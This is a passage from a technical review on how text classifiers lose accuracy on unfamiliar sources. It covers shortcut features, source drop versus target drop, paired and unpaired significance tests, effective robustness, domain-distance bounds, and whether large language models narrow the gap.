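# Text classifiers on unfamiliar sources: how the loss of accuracy is measured, and whether large language models reduce it

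## What a text classifier learns and why a new source can mislead it

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter separates spam from legitimate mail, and a sentiment classifier separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A genre classifier sorts documents by type (news report, instruction manual, product review), whatever their subject. Developers usually derive the sorting rule automatically from texts that people have labelled, so the rule depends on where those texts came from.

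The source of a set of texts is the corpus, platform, publisher or document type it comes from. "Domain" is a looser word for a group of texts that share either a topic or a source. Test texts are in-distribution if they come from the same source or topic as the training texts, and out-of-distribution if they do not. Most classifiers score lower on out-of-distribution texts than on in-distribution texts, and the difference is called the out-of-distribution gap.

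### Three ways to make a classifier

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned to predict missing words from their context in a large body of unlabelled text. Common choices are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining data. The developer adds a layer that outputs a probability for each class and then runs labelled texts through the network. After each small batch, the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the correct classes slightly more probable. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) trained genre classifiers this way in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*. They passed their labelled documents through BERT and RoBERTa up to six times and chose the number of passes that gave the best score on a separate validation set.

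A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, can classify text without further training. The developer writes a prompt that names the classes, may define them, and asks which one fits a given text. This is called zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no labelled examples. In that case, how the model interprets a label such as "FAQ page" or "hateful" depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

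The developer can also place a few labelled texts, called in-context examples, in the prompt before the new text. This method is known as few-shot classification. The examples do not change the model's weights, but they can influence its answer, and they too come from a particular source. Five sample FAQs about hurricanes could in principle mislead an LLM much as several hundred could mislead a fine-tuned model.

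### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 web pages, of which 50 are FAQs. A classifier labels 40 pages as FAQs and is right about 30 of them. It labels 970 pages correctly (30 FAQs and 940 other pages), so its accuracy, the share of all pages that it labels correctly, is 97%. That is only two percentage points higher than the 95% that a program would reach by never labeling a page as an FAQ.

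Precision and recall describe the performance on one class. Precision is the share of the pages labelled FAQ that really are FAQs, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of the real FAQs that the classifier finds, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.67 for the FAQ class. The same calculation for the other pages gives 0.98. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, 0.83 in this case, and it gives the 50 FAQs as much influence as the 950 other pages. The program that never answers "FAQ" would get a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

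All of these scores depend on a final decision about each text. Many classifiers also produce a number, such as a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text counts as positive. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on this threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. A classifier can keep a high AUROC on a new source and still make many mistakes there, because the old threshold no longer separates positive from negative texts well.

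### What changes when the source changes

Moving to a new source can change the texts, the class proportions and the meaning of the labels at the same time, so a lower score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Product reviews show how texts can differ between sources. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) contrasts book reviews, where a typical complaint is that the "plot is very predictable", with reviews of kitchen appliances, where customers write that a product is "a breeze to clean up" or is "leaking on my countertop". A simple word-based classifier trained only on book reviews has no basis for treating "leaking" as a complaint. Such a change in the distribution of the texts, P(X), is known as covariate shift, the standard term used in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

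The class proportions, P(Y), can change even if each class looks the same as before. Take a spam filter that catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate messages. In a collection of 1,000 messages where half are spam, it flags 475, of which 450 are spam, so its precision is 95%. On a platform where only 2% of messages are spam, it flags 67 out of 1,000, and only 18 of those are spam. Precision falls to 27%, even though the filter's error rates on spam and on legitimate messages are unchanged, while accuracy rises slightly, from 92.5% to 94.9%.

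The third possibility is that the annotators on the new source meant something different by the label, so P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the text, has changed. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) uses Amazon reviews with one to five stars and counts three stars or fewer as negative. Another team could reasonably count three stars as positive, and the same lukewarm review would then have opposite labels in the two collections. A classifier that had learned the first team's rule perfectly would be marked wrong on three-star reviews in the second collection, and more training on the first collection would not help.

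Theoretical work often assumes that this last change does not happen. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade assume that a single predictor is right for both sources, and report that this holds at least approximately for their tasks. The assumption seems plausible for star ratings, which the reviewers supply themselves, but it is much riskier where annotators have to interpret a category, as with hate speech. Even genre labels are less stable than they look. In *The Web Library of Babel*, Sharoff, Wu and Markert (2010) compared several collections of web pages and found considerably different pages in the "FAQ" class of one and the "help" class of another, although the two classes should match. When two of the authors independently labelled the same 250 random pages, their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they could assign only one of the eight categories reliably.

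### Shortcuts

One of those collections, SANTINIS, contains 1,400 web pages in seven genres, and all of its FAQs came from two websites, one on hurricanes and the other on tax advice. Sharoff and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the collection. This simple type of classifier gives each word or string of characters a weight for each class. The features that counted most towards "FAQ" included "hurricanes", "tropical", "typhoons" and "tax".

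Within SANTINIS this rule works well, because a page about hurricanes there is very probably an FAQ. Elsewhere it fails, because it raises the FAQ score of a news report about a hurricane and does nothing for an FAQ about washing machines. A feature that predicts the label in the training source but not in others is a shortcut, though many papers call it a "spurious correlation" or "annotation artifact". *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives the common definition of a spurious feature as one that correlates with the label without causally affecting it. A page is an FAQ because it sets out questions with their answers, not because it mentions a hurricane.

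Annotators can also create shortcuts. Li and colleagues describe this in natural language inference, where a classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. Annotators often wrote contradictions for the training data by negating the original sentence, so models learned to connect words such as "no" and "never" with the label "contradiction".

The usual test does not reveal any of this. Sharoff and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits a collection into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. The test FAQs therefore come from the same two websites as the training FAQs, and the hurricane rule works on them. The SANTINIS classifier scored 96.2% in this test, but its accuracy on seven other collections ranged from 4.1% to 40.4%.

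Shortcuts are probably not the whole reason for that collapse. The 96.2% matches the paper's figure for the seven original SANTINIS genres, whereas the tests on other collections used a common scheme of eight broad genres, which required translating each collection's labels. SANTINIS also covers only genres peculiar to the internet, while the collection with the 4.1% score, the Brown Corpus, consists of printed American prose, including fiction. No classifier can recognise a genre that its training data leaves out. Still, high scores call for caution, because they may be easier to reach on narrow data. A classifier trained on a sample of random web pages, far more varied than SANTINIS, scored only 54.4% on its own collection.

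A classifier that has learned no shortcut can still lose accuracy when the texts change, because the words it relies on may be missing. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* gives an extreme example from spam detection, where text messages use many shortened words and e-mails are more formal. A classifier trained on text messages mislabelled 52.2% of e-mails, against 7.3% for one trained on e-mail. The e-mail classifier mislabelled 80.4% of text messages. Missing words alone would be unlikely to make a two-class classifier so much less accurate than random guessing, so some of what it had learned must have favoured the wrong label.

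### From product reviews to pretrained transformers

In an influential early study of sentiment analysis, *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) trained classifiers on reviews from one Amazon product category and applied them to another, using books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Labelling reviews for every category was impractical, so they used unlabelled reviews to adjust a classifier to the new category, a form of domain adaptation. Their method links words peculiar to one category with words that both categories share, and they report that it cut the error due to the move by 46% on average compared with an ordinary supervised classifier. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* later gave figures for the same reviews without adaptation. A classifier trained on kitchen appliances mislabelled 27.7% of book reviews, against 14.5% for one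 trained on books, but moving from electronics to kitchen appliances raised the error only from 9.5% to 11.0%. By 2020 pretrained transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT, had replaced word-counting methods in much of the field. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared them with older models on seven datasets, without adapting either to the new texts, and found that the transformers still lost accuracy, but usually less than the older models did.

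The clearest comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues uses two collections of film reviews. IMDb holds full-length reviews by ordinary viewers, and SST holds short extracts from professional critics. The table gives the accuracy they report, in percent. The LSTM and the ConvNet are older types of neural network, and here they take word2vec word vectors as input.

| Model | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST | Trained on SST, tested on SST | Trained on SST, tested on IMDb |
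|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| LSTM | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| ConvNet | 91.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 92.8 |

The LSTM is within five points of RoBERTa on IMDb but 27 points behind on SST. This contrast slightly overstates the transformers' advantage, because the same LSTM with a different set of word vectors lost 11 points rather than 26, and the ConvNet lost 8. BERT still did better than these, losing about 4 points.

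The size of the loss also depends heavily on which sources the classifier is trained and tested on. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of one type of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested them on another, most models lost very little accuracy. BERT performed well when moved between reviews of men's and women's clothing, but poorly between baby clothing and music.

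Some apparent losses of accuracy on a new source reflect a harder test rather than a failure to transfer. On a reading-comprehension dataset, BERT Base trained on questions about CNN articles scored 53.2% on CNN questions and 46.7% on *Daily Mail* questions. The model trained on the *Daily Mail* scored 48.2% on *Daily Mail* questions and 51.8% on CNN questions. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the two test sets differ in difficulty. Distinguishing a harder test from a failure to transfer requires two measures, the source drop and the target drop.

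The confidence of older models was also a poor sign of whether a text was unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on the film reviews in SST and checked whether they were less confident about texts from other sources. AUROC measures how often a text from another source gets lower confidence than a review. RoBERTa averaged 88.7% and the LSTM 49.3%, which is no better than chance. The bag-of-words model scored 17% on newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and space, so it was usually more confident about the posts than about the reviews.

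It is less clear why pretraining helps. Larger versions of BERT did not have narrower gaps than smaller versions. RoBERTa did better than BERT Large, and one of the main differences between them is RoBERTa's larger pretraining corpus. But the quantity of text cannot be the full explanation, because the GloVe word vectors in some of the older models came from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT. Pretraining also does not help with every kind of unfamiliar text. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found the pretrained transformers less robust than traditional ones on noisy data.

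So results up to BERT and RoBERTa don't firmly predict how LLMs will perform, since LLMs are far larger and trained on far more text. A zero-shot LLM has at least one obvious advantage, which is that it hasn't learned from a small set of labelled FAQs to treat hurricanes as a sign of an FAQ. But it may interpret a label differently from the annotators, and in-context examples from a narrow source can reintroduce that source's bias. Roussinov and Sharoff found a performance gap between topics in GPT-3 and, in a small exploratory study, in ChatGPT, but those models are now several generations old. Pretrained transformers lost less accuracy than earlier models when the source changed, and it remains to be seen whether LLM classifiers lose even less.

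## How the loss of accuracy is defined and tested

A classifier's score on a new source means little on its own. Researchers can compare it with the same classifier's score on the source it was trained on, or with the score of a classifier trained and tested on the new source. The two comparisons can give very different results and need different statistical tests.

### Source drop and target drop

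Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define both comparisons from three scores. SS is the score of a model on the source it was trained on, ST is the same model's score on the new source, and TT is the score on the new source of a model trained there. Then

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Suppose a model scores 90 on the source it was trained on and 76 on a new source, where a model trained on the new source scores 78. The source drop is 14 points (90 − 76) and the target drop is 2 (78 − 76). The other 12 points are SS − TT, the difference between the two models' scores on their own sources (90 − 78). Most of the apparent loss comes from the new source being a harder test, since even a model trained on it scores only 78. In general, the source drop equals the target drop plus SS − TT.

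Sometimes most of the loss remains after this correction. In the film-review experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, the LSTM's source drop from IMDb to SST was 26 points and its target drop was 24 points (87.5 − 63.7), so nearly all of the loss was a failure to transfer.

Either drop can be negative. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary sources, A, B and C. Models trained and tested on the same source score 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

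| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| B | A | 95 | −15 | −5 |
| B | C | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| C | A | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| C | B | 75 | −5 | 5 |

The model trained on A scores 15 points lower on C than on A, yet it does better on C than a model trained on C. The model trained on C scores 10 points higher on A than on C, but a model trained on A would score 10 points higher still. Over all six moves, the average source drop and the average target drop are both 2.5 points. They must be equal because every home score enters both averages equally often. The averages differ when a study tests only on harder sources. For the moves from A to B, A to C and B to C, the average source drop is 15 points and the average target drop is 1.7. This is a real risk because many robustness studies use deliberately difficult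 test sets.

A negative target drop means that a model trained on the target source did worse there than a model trained on a different source. This may just be noise, but Calderon and colleagues also suggest another explanation, using mathematics problems as an example. A model trained on elementary problems can solve the few easy ones in a graduate set, whereas a model trained only on graduate problems may learn nothing because they are too hard.

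If a study can afford only a few pairs of sources, the target drop is usually the steadier measure. Calderon and colleagues show that, when the two sources are independent random draws,

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 × [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

Here Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, which is large when two scores rise and fall together. The target drop therefore varies less when the score on the new source depends more on how hard that source is than on how well the model did on its original source. This was true in all seven of their tasks, for both fine-tuned models and few-shot LLMs.

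The drawback of the target drop is that measuring it requires enough labelled texts from the new source to train a second model, and a developer who had those texts would probably just use them. The two models also need similar amounts of training data. If the old source has 10,000 labelled texts and the new one has 300, TT will be low for lack of data, and the target drop will look small or even negative. Calderon and colleagues avoided this by giving every source within a task the same number of labelled texts. Experiments that keep the test texts fixed and change only the topic of the training texts also measure a target drop.

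For a few-shot LLM, the training source is the source of the in-context examples. A zero-shot LLM has neither drop, because it uses no labelled examples. If it scores 85% on one collection and 75% on another, the difference reflects how hard each collection is and how closely the model's use of the labels matches the annotators'. Comparing that difference with a fine-tuned model's source drop is common, but the two numbers measure different things.

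### How class proportions alone create a gap

A source drop can appear even if a classifier handles each class exactly as well as before. Take a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, meaning that it wrongly flags 10% of negative texts. Among 1,000 texts of which half are positive, it makes 450 correct and 50 false detections and misses 50 positives, so its F1 score for the positive class is 0.90. On a source where only 5% of texts are positive, it makes 45 correct and 95 false detections and misses 5. Its F1 score falls to

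2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 95 + 5) = 0.47

Macro-F1 falls less, from 0.90 to 0.71, because the F1 score for the negative class rises. Accuracy stays at 90%, so a paper that reported only accuracy would not show the 43-point loss in F1 for the positive class.

A target drop removes part of this effect, since both models are tested on data in which 5% of texts are positive. But a model trained on the new source will have learned that positives are rare, so it will usually flag fewer texts. Even if it ranks texts no better than the old model, its stricter threshold might give it a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, for an F1 of 0.67. The target drop is then 20 points, most of which the developer could recover by moving the old model's threshold.

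Calderon and colleagues tested the effect of class proportions on question answering, where some questions have no answer in the text. They first fixed the share of unanswerable questions at 20% in every source, then let it vary between 5% and 40%. For RoBERTa Base, the average drop hardly changed (0.9 and 0.7 points), but the worst source drop rose from 6.3 to 15.7 points and the worst target drop from 5.0 to 24.4. Because the task was not ordinary text classification and the researchers resampled the questions, the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result shows that using the target drop does not fully protect against differences in class proportions. The simplest safeguard is to use the same class proportions in all test sets, as Calderon and colleagues did for their classification tasks. Where that would make the test unrealistic, researchers can compare recall and the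 false-positive rate for each source to see what has changed.

### Paired and unpaired tests

Even a drop measured on well-matched data may be due to chance, because a test set is a sample of the texts a source could supply. The right statistical test depends on whether the two scores come from the same texts.

For a target drop they do. The standard choice for accuracy is McNemar's test, which ignores all texts that both models classify correctly and all that both get wrong. Let b be the number of texts that only the model trained on the new source gets right, and c the number that only the model trained elsewhere gets right. If the models are equally accurate, b and c should differ only by chance. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using H2OML* (2025) gives the statistic, here with b and c as the counts:

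χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For large samples, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With few disagreements, it is safer to use an exact binomial test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss.

On a test set of 1,000 texts, the models that score 78% and 76% differ by 20 correct classifications. If b is 80 and c is 60, the statistic is 20² / 140 = 2.86, with a p-value of about 0.09, so the 2-point drop is not significant. If b is 40 and c is 20, the drop is still 2 points, but the statistic is 20² / 60 = 6.67 and the p-value is about 0.01. The models disagree less often in the second case, so a drop of this size is less likely to arise by chance. Both b and c must be counts of texts, because using proportions here would make the statistic 1,000 times too small.

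A source drop compares one model's scores on two separate sets of texts, so there are no pairs to match. For accuracy, the usual method compares two independent proportions. If the model scores 90% on 1,000 home texts and 76% on 1,000 new ones, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) = 0.0165

and the 95% confidence interval for the source drop runs from about 10.8 to 17.2 points. The same calculation would be a poor choice for the target drop. It gives a p-value of about 0.29 whether b and c are 80 and 60 or 40 and 20, because it ignores the fact that both models saw the same texts. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, even advises researchers never to use a test of two proportions to compare learning algorithms, since in some situations it often finds differences that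 do not exist. That advice does not rule out its use for one fixed model on two independent test sets.

F1 needs other methods, because it is not an average of right and wrong answers. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend a randomization test for comparing two models on the same texts. A program swaps the two models' predictions on each text with probability one half, then recalculates the difference in F1 over all the texts. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of differences expected by chance if the two models were interchangeable. The observed difference is significant if it lies far out in the tails of that distribution.

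The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any score. From a test set of 1,000 texts, a program draws 1,000 texts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and calculates the drop on this new sample. After, say, 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a target drop, each sample must contain the same texts for both models. For a source drop, the program resamples the home texts and the new texts separately. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) presents the bootstrap as an alternative to intervals based on the normal distribution when the computation is feasible.

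### When the single text is the wrong unit

All of these calculations treat each text as independent evidence, but experiments on unfamiliar sources often violate that assumption. Suppose a researcher tests an LLM on 20 topics with 50 texts each, and uses the same five in-context examples for every text in a topic. One misleading example can then cause errors on many of that topic's texts.

If errors among the 50 texts in each topic have a correlation of only 0.05, the standard formula for clustered data gives a variance for the overall score that is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large as for independent texts. The 1,000 texts then carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. A bootstrap over single texts would ignore this correlation and give an interval that is far too narrow. To account for it, the program resamples whole topics, drawing 20 with replacement and keeping all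 the texts in each.

A paired t-test over topics is a simpler alternative. Suppose the target drops on eight topics are 5, 1, 3, −2, 4, 0, 6 and 3 points. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 2.67, so

t = 2.5 / (2.67 / √8) = 2.65

With seven degrees of freedom the threshold is 2.36, and the average drop is significant. The result applies to topics of this kind in general, not just to these eight. But the test assumes that the eight drops are independent. If a study tests every ordered pair of six topics, it gets 30 drops from six trained models, and one bad model affects ten of them, five in which it is tested on a new topic and five in which it is the home-trained model for comparison. Overlapping training sets cause a similar problem, which is why Dietterich also warns against using the paired t-test over repeated random splits of one dataset.

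Training also adds variation, because fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds produces somewhat different classifiers. McNemar's test doesn't capture this variation, since it compares only two particular trained classifiers. The variation may matter more on new sources than on the source used for training. Calderon and colleagues followed their models through successive passes over the training data and found that average scores settled within a few passes, while the lowest score on a new source kept fluctuating a lot.

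Dietterich found that McNemar's test was the only one of five with an acceptable rate of false findings when a researcher can train only once. For ten training runs, he recommends the 5×2 cross-validation test, which directly measures the effect of the training set by splitting the data in half five times and training on each half in turn. Researchers can also train several models from different seeds and compare the averages. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained each image model five times and applied Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances. They rejected McNemar's test because their main measure was AUROC, which depends on continuous scores rather than right and wrong answers. With an LLM, the equivalent of a new training run is a new draw of in-context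 examples, in a new order and perhaps with a reworded instruction.

### Power and multiple comparisons

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, and Card and colleagues found that language-processing experiments often fall short. In one of their examples, a new model is truly 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one. The two agree on 90% of texts (both right or both wrong), only the new model is right on 6%, and only the old one is right on 4%. McNemar's test detects this difference about a quarter of the time with 500 test texts and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. More agreement between the models also raises the power, and 500 texts would be enough if they agreed on 97.5% of them.

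Low power also distorts the findings that reach significance. In the 500-text example, only an unusually large observed difference can be significant, so the significant results average almost 4 points, about 1.9 times the true difference. In experiments with even lower power, a significant result can even have the wrong sign. If journals and conferences favour significant results, the literature will exaggerate drops in accuracy between sources.

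Many familiar test sets are too small to reliably detect the differences that researchers look for. Card and colleagues estimated that SST-2, a sentiment test of 1,821 texts, could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.0 point or more over the best model of May 2020, but papers that claimed a new best result on it reported an average gain of 0.6 points. Studies of LLMs face the same problem because each answer costs money. Calderon and colleagues limited their few-shot results to 600 examples per task, too few to reliably detect a drop of about a point for any one pair of sources.

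Running many tests increases the risk of false positives. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025. It is simple, but its strictness reduces the power to detect real differences.

Calderon and colleagues applied the correction to 14 tests, one for fine-tuned models and one for few-shot LLMs in each of seven tasks, with a threshold of 0.0036. They tested whether the six possible orderings of SS, TT and ST were equally common, as they would expect if a change of source had no effect. Thirteen p-values were below 0.001, and the one for few-shot question answering was 0.004, just above the threshold. The correction is sound, but the test is less convincing, because the orderings would not be equally common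 even if the training source made no difference. Some test sets would still be harder than others, so ST and TT would be close together and SS would rarely fall between them. It would be better to test whether TT exceeds ST more often than the reverse.

### Comparing two gaps

The claim that LLMs lose less accuracy than fine-tuned classifiers needs a test of the difference between the two gaps. A common mistake is to test each gap separately. Suppose model A loses 3 points and model B loses 5, each with a standard error of 1.7. Model A's gap is not significant (p = 0.08) and model B's is (p = 0.003), but this does not show that A is more robust. The gaps differ by only 2 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.4, so the data are quite compatible with equal gaps.

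Both models usually classify the same texts, so their estimates are not independent. A bootstrap can account for this. Each round draws one sample of texts, calculates both models' gaps on it and subtracts one from the other. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, one gap is significantly smaller than the other. When the same texts are difficult for both models, this method is often more sensitive than treating the gaps as independent.

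A gap that is not significant is just as easy to misread. In the McNemar example with 80 and 60 disagreements, the 2-point drop in target accuracy had a p-value of 0.09, but its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points. The data do not rule out a 4-point drop, so it would be wrong to say that the classifier "transfers without loss".

To show that a gap is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest gap that would not matter in practice, for instance 2 points, ideally before seeing any results. Two one-sided tests then check whether the gap is above −2 and below 2. At the 5% level, the gap passes both tests if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. In the example, the interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the test does not show that the gap is negligible. With a much larger test set, the interval might run from 0.3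 to 1.7 points, and the gap would be both statistically significant and small enough to ignore.

### Effective robustness

A small gap can result from a weak model, which has less accuracy to lose than a strong one. A classifier that guesses at random on balanced test sets has no gap. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, but is still slightly more accurate on the new test set.

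To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues looked at how the two scores normally go together. They tested 204 image classifiers and found that accuracy on the standard test set was a good predictor of accuracy on several new ones. The relationship is close to a straight line on the logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% counts for about as much there as a rise from 50% to 67%. From this line they calculate β(x), the accuracy on the new test set that they would expect from an ordinary model with accuracy x on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model f is

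ρ(f) = accuracy on the new test set − β(accuracy on the standard test set)

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new one, and those that score 90% usually score 78%. The model that fell from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of 7 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −2 points.

A model can have high effective robustness, lying well above the line, and still have low accuracy on the new data, as *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test set caused by a remedy. Some of their models had been trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. On one set of video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of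 6.7 points, but this training reduced their accuracy by an average of 8.5 points.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the measure to language. They used the question-answering dataset SQuAD as the home source and 15 other datasets as new sources, and fitted the line to fully fine-tuned models. The roughly 350 models they tested were from the generation of GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT, well before current LLMs. Models that answered from an instruction or a few examples lay above the line. But the best model with in-context examples did about as well on the new datasets as the best fine-tuned model and scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD, so its greater robustness came from its lower SQuAD score.

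Putting LLMs and fine-tuned classifiers on one line also raises a deeper problem, because SQuAD is the home source of a model trained on it but not of a zero-shot LLM. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem for image models by predicting the new score from accuracy on several home test sets, which together cover the training data of all the models. This is hard for LLMs because their training data are vast and often secret. Reporting all the scores, and not just ρ, at least lets readers see where an advantage comes from.

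### Distance between sources

All the measures so far need labelled texts from the new source. Often a developer has only unlabelled texts and wants to know in advance how much accuracy a classifier is likely to lose. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this performance prediction. One approach is to measure how much the new source differs from the one the classifier was trained on.

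The best-known theory comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h that chooses between two classes, they prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the training source and the new source. Any two classifiers from the family under study, such as all linear classifiers, disagree at some rate on each source. The distance d is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair of classifiers can produce. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two sources that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

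To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the new source, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher than on the training source, by the definition of d. On the training source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound, because the errors of h* on the two sources sum to λ.

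The term λ covers changes in the meaning of the labels. Suppose the two teams that give three-star reviews opposite labels have collections with exactly the same kinds of reviews, 20% of them with three stars. The distance is zero, but any classifier is wrong about each three-star review under one of the two rules, so λ is at least 0.20. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that removing all distance between the texts may not be enough. Estimating λ requires labels from the new source. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that it was negligible for their Amazon reviews, which is plausible because they discarded all reviews with three stars.

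In the theory, the counterpart to the target drop is the excess error, which is how much higher a source-trained classifier's error is on the new source than the best classifier's. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a bound on this excess. In the version by Ben-David and colleagues, it is at most d + 2λ, plus a term for the limited size of the training sample.

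These bounds are of little use for predicting error rates. When researchers estimate d from samples, they must add a term for sampling error. With the 1,600 word features that Ben-David and colleagues used and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each source, that term alone is nearly 10, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and they use the theory as a guide to which quantities matter.

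The distance itself is also too hard to compute exactly, so researchers use a substitute, the proxy A-distance. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) describes the procedure. A researcher mixes texts from both sources, trains a linear classifier on part of the mixture to guess which source each text came from, and measures its error rate e on the rest. The proxy A-distance is

2(1 − 2e)

With equal numbers of texts from each source, a classifier that can only guess has an error rate e of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. The distance is 1.6 if the classifier is wrong about 10% of texts and 2 if it is never wrong. Calculating the distance does not require class labels.

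This number is easy to over-interpret, because a classifier may guess the source from a copyright line at the foot of every page, which need not affect sentiment or genre classification. The number also cannot replace d in the bound, because a valid guarantee would need an upper limit on the true distance, and Ben-David and colleagues note that their estimate of this kind is a lower limit.

Distance between sources has some support as a rough way to rank them. When Ben-David and colleagues tested classifiers on clothing reviews, training on more distant product categories led to higher error. Calderon and colleagues used a different distance, based on how often each word occurs in the two sources. For fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, its rank correlation was 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In natural language inference, the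 correlation with the target drop was only 0.16. For few-shot LLMs, it was 0.12 in sentiment analysis and no higher than 0.26 in any task, so a developer who chose in-context examples by this distance would learn very little about the resulting loss of accuracy.

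## Experiments on fine-tuned classifiers that change only the topic

A move to a new source usually changes the topics, the writing style and the annotators' habits at once. To measure the effect of topic alone, a researcher can train two classifiers on texts from the same sources, one on the test topic and the other on different topics. Both are then tested on the same texts, and the difference between their scores is a target drop. Roussinov and Sharoff ran this experiment on genre classification, which suits it because a text of any genre can in principle be about any topic.

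### The genre corpus and the topic model

Roussinov and Sharoff knew of no large corpus with enough genres, so they combined six existing collections and used the origin of each text as its genre label.

| Genre | Source | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Hyperpartisan, a corpus of opinionated news articles | 126,755 |
| Instruction | StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 127,472 |
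| News | Giga News, a corpus of newswire reports | 16,389 |
| Personal | Stories from personal blogs | 16,432 |
| Information | Wikipedia | 97,575 |
| Review | Amazon product reviews | 1,302,495 |

To sort these texts by topic, they trained a topic model on a separate corpus, ukWac, which holds 2.3 million web pages from .uk addresses. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, without using any labels. This one gives each word w a vector ρ_w and each topic k a vector α_k. The probability of a word within a topic is

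P(w | k) = exp(ρ_w · α_k) / Σ_v exp(ρ_v · α_k)

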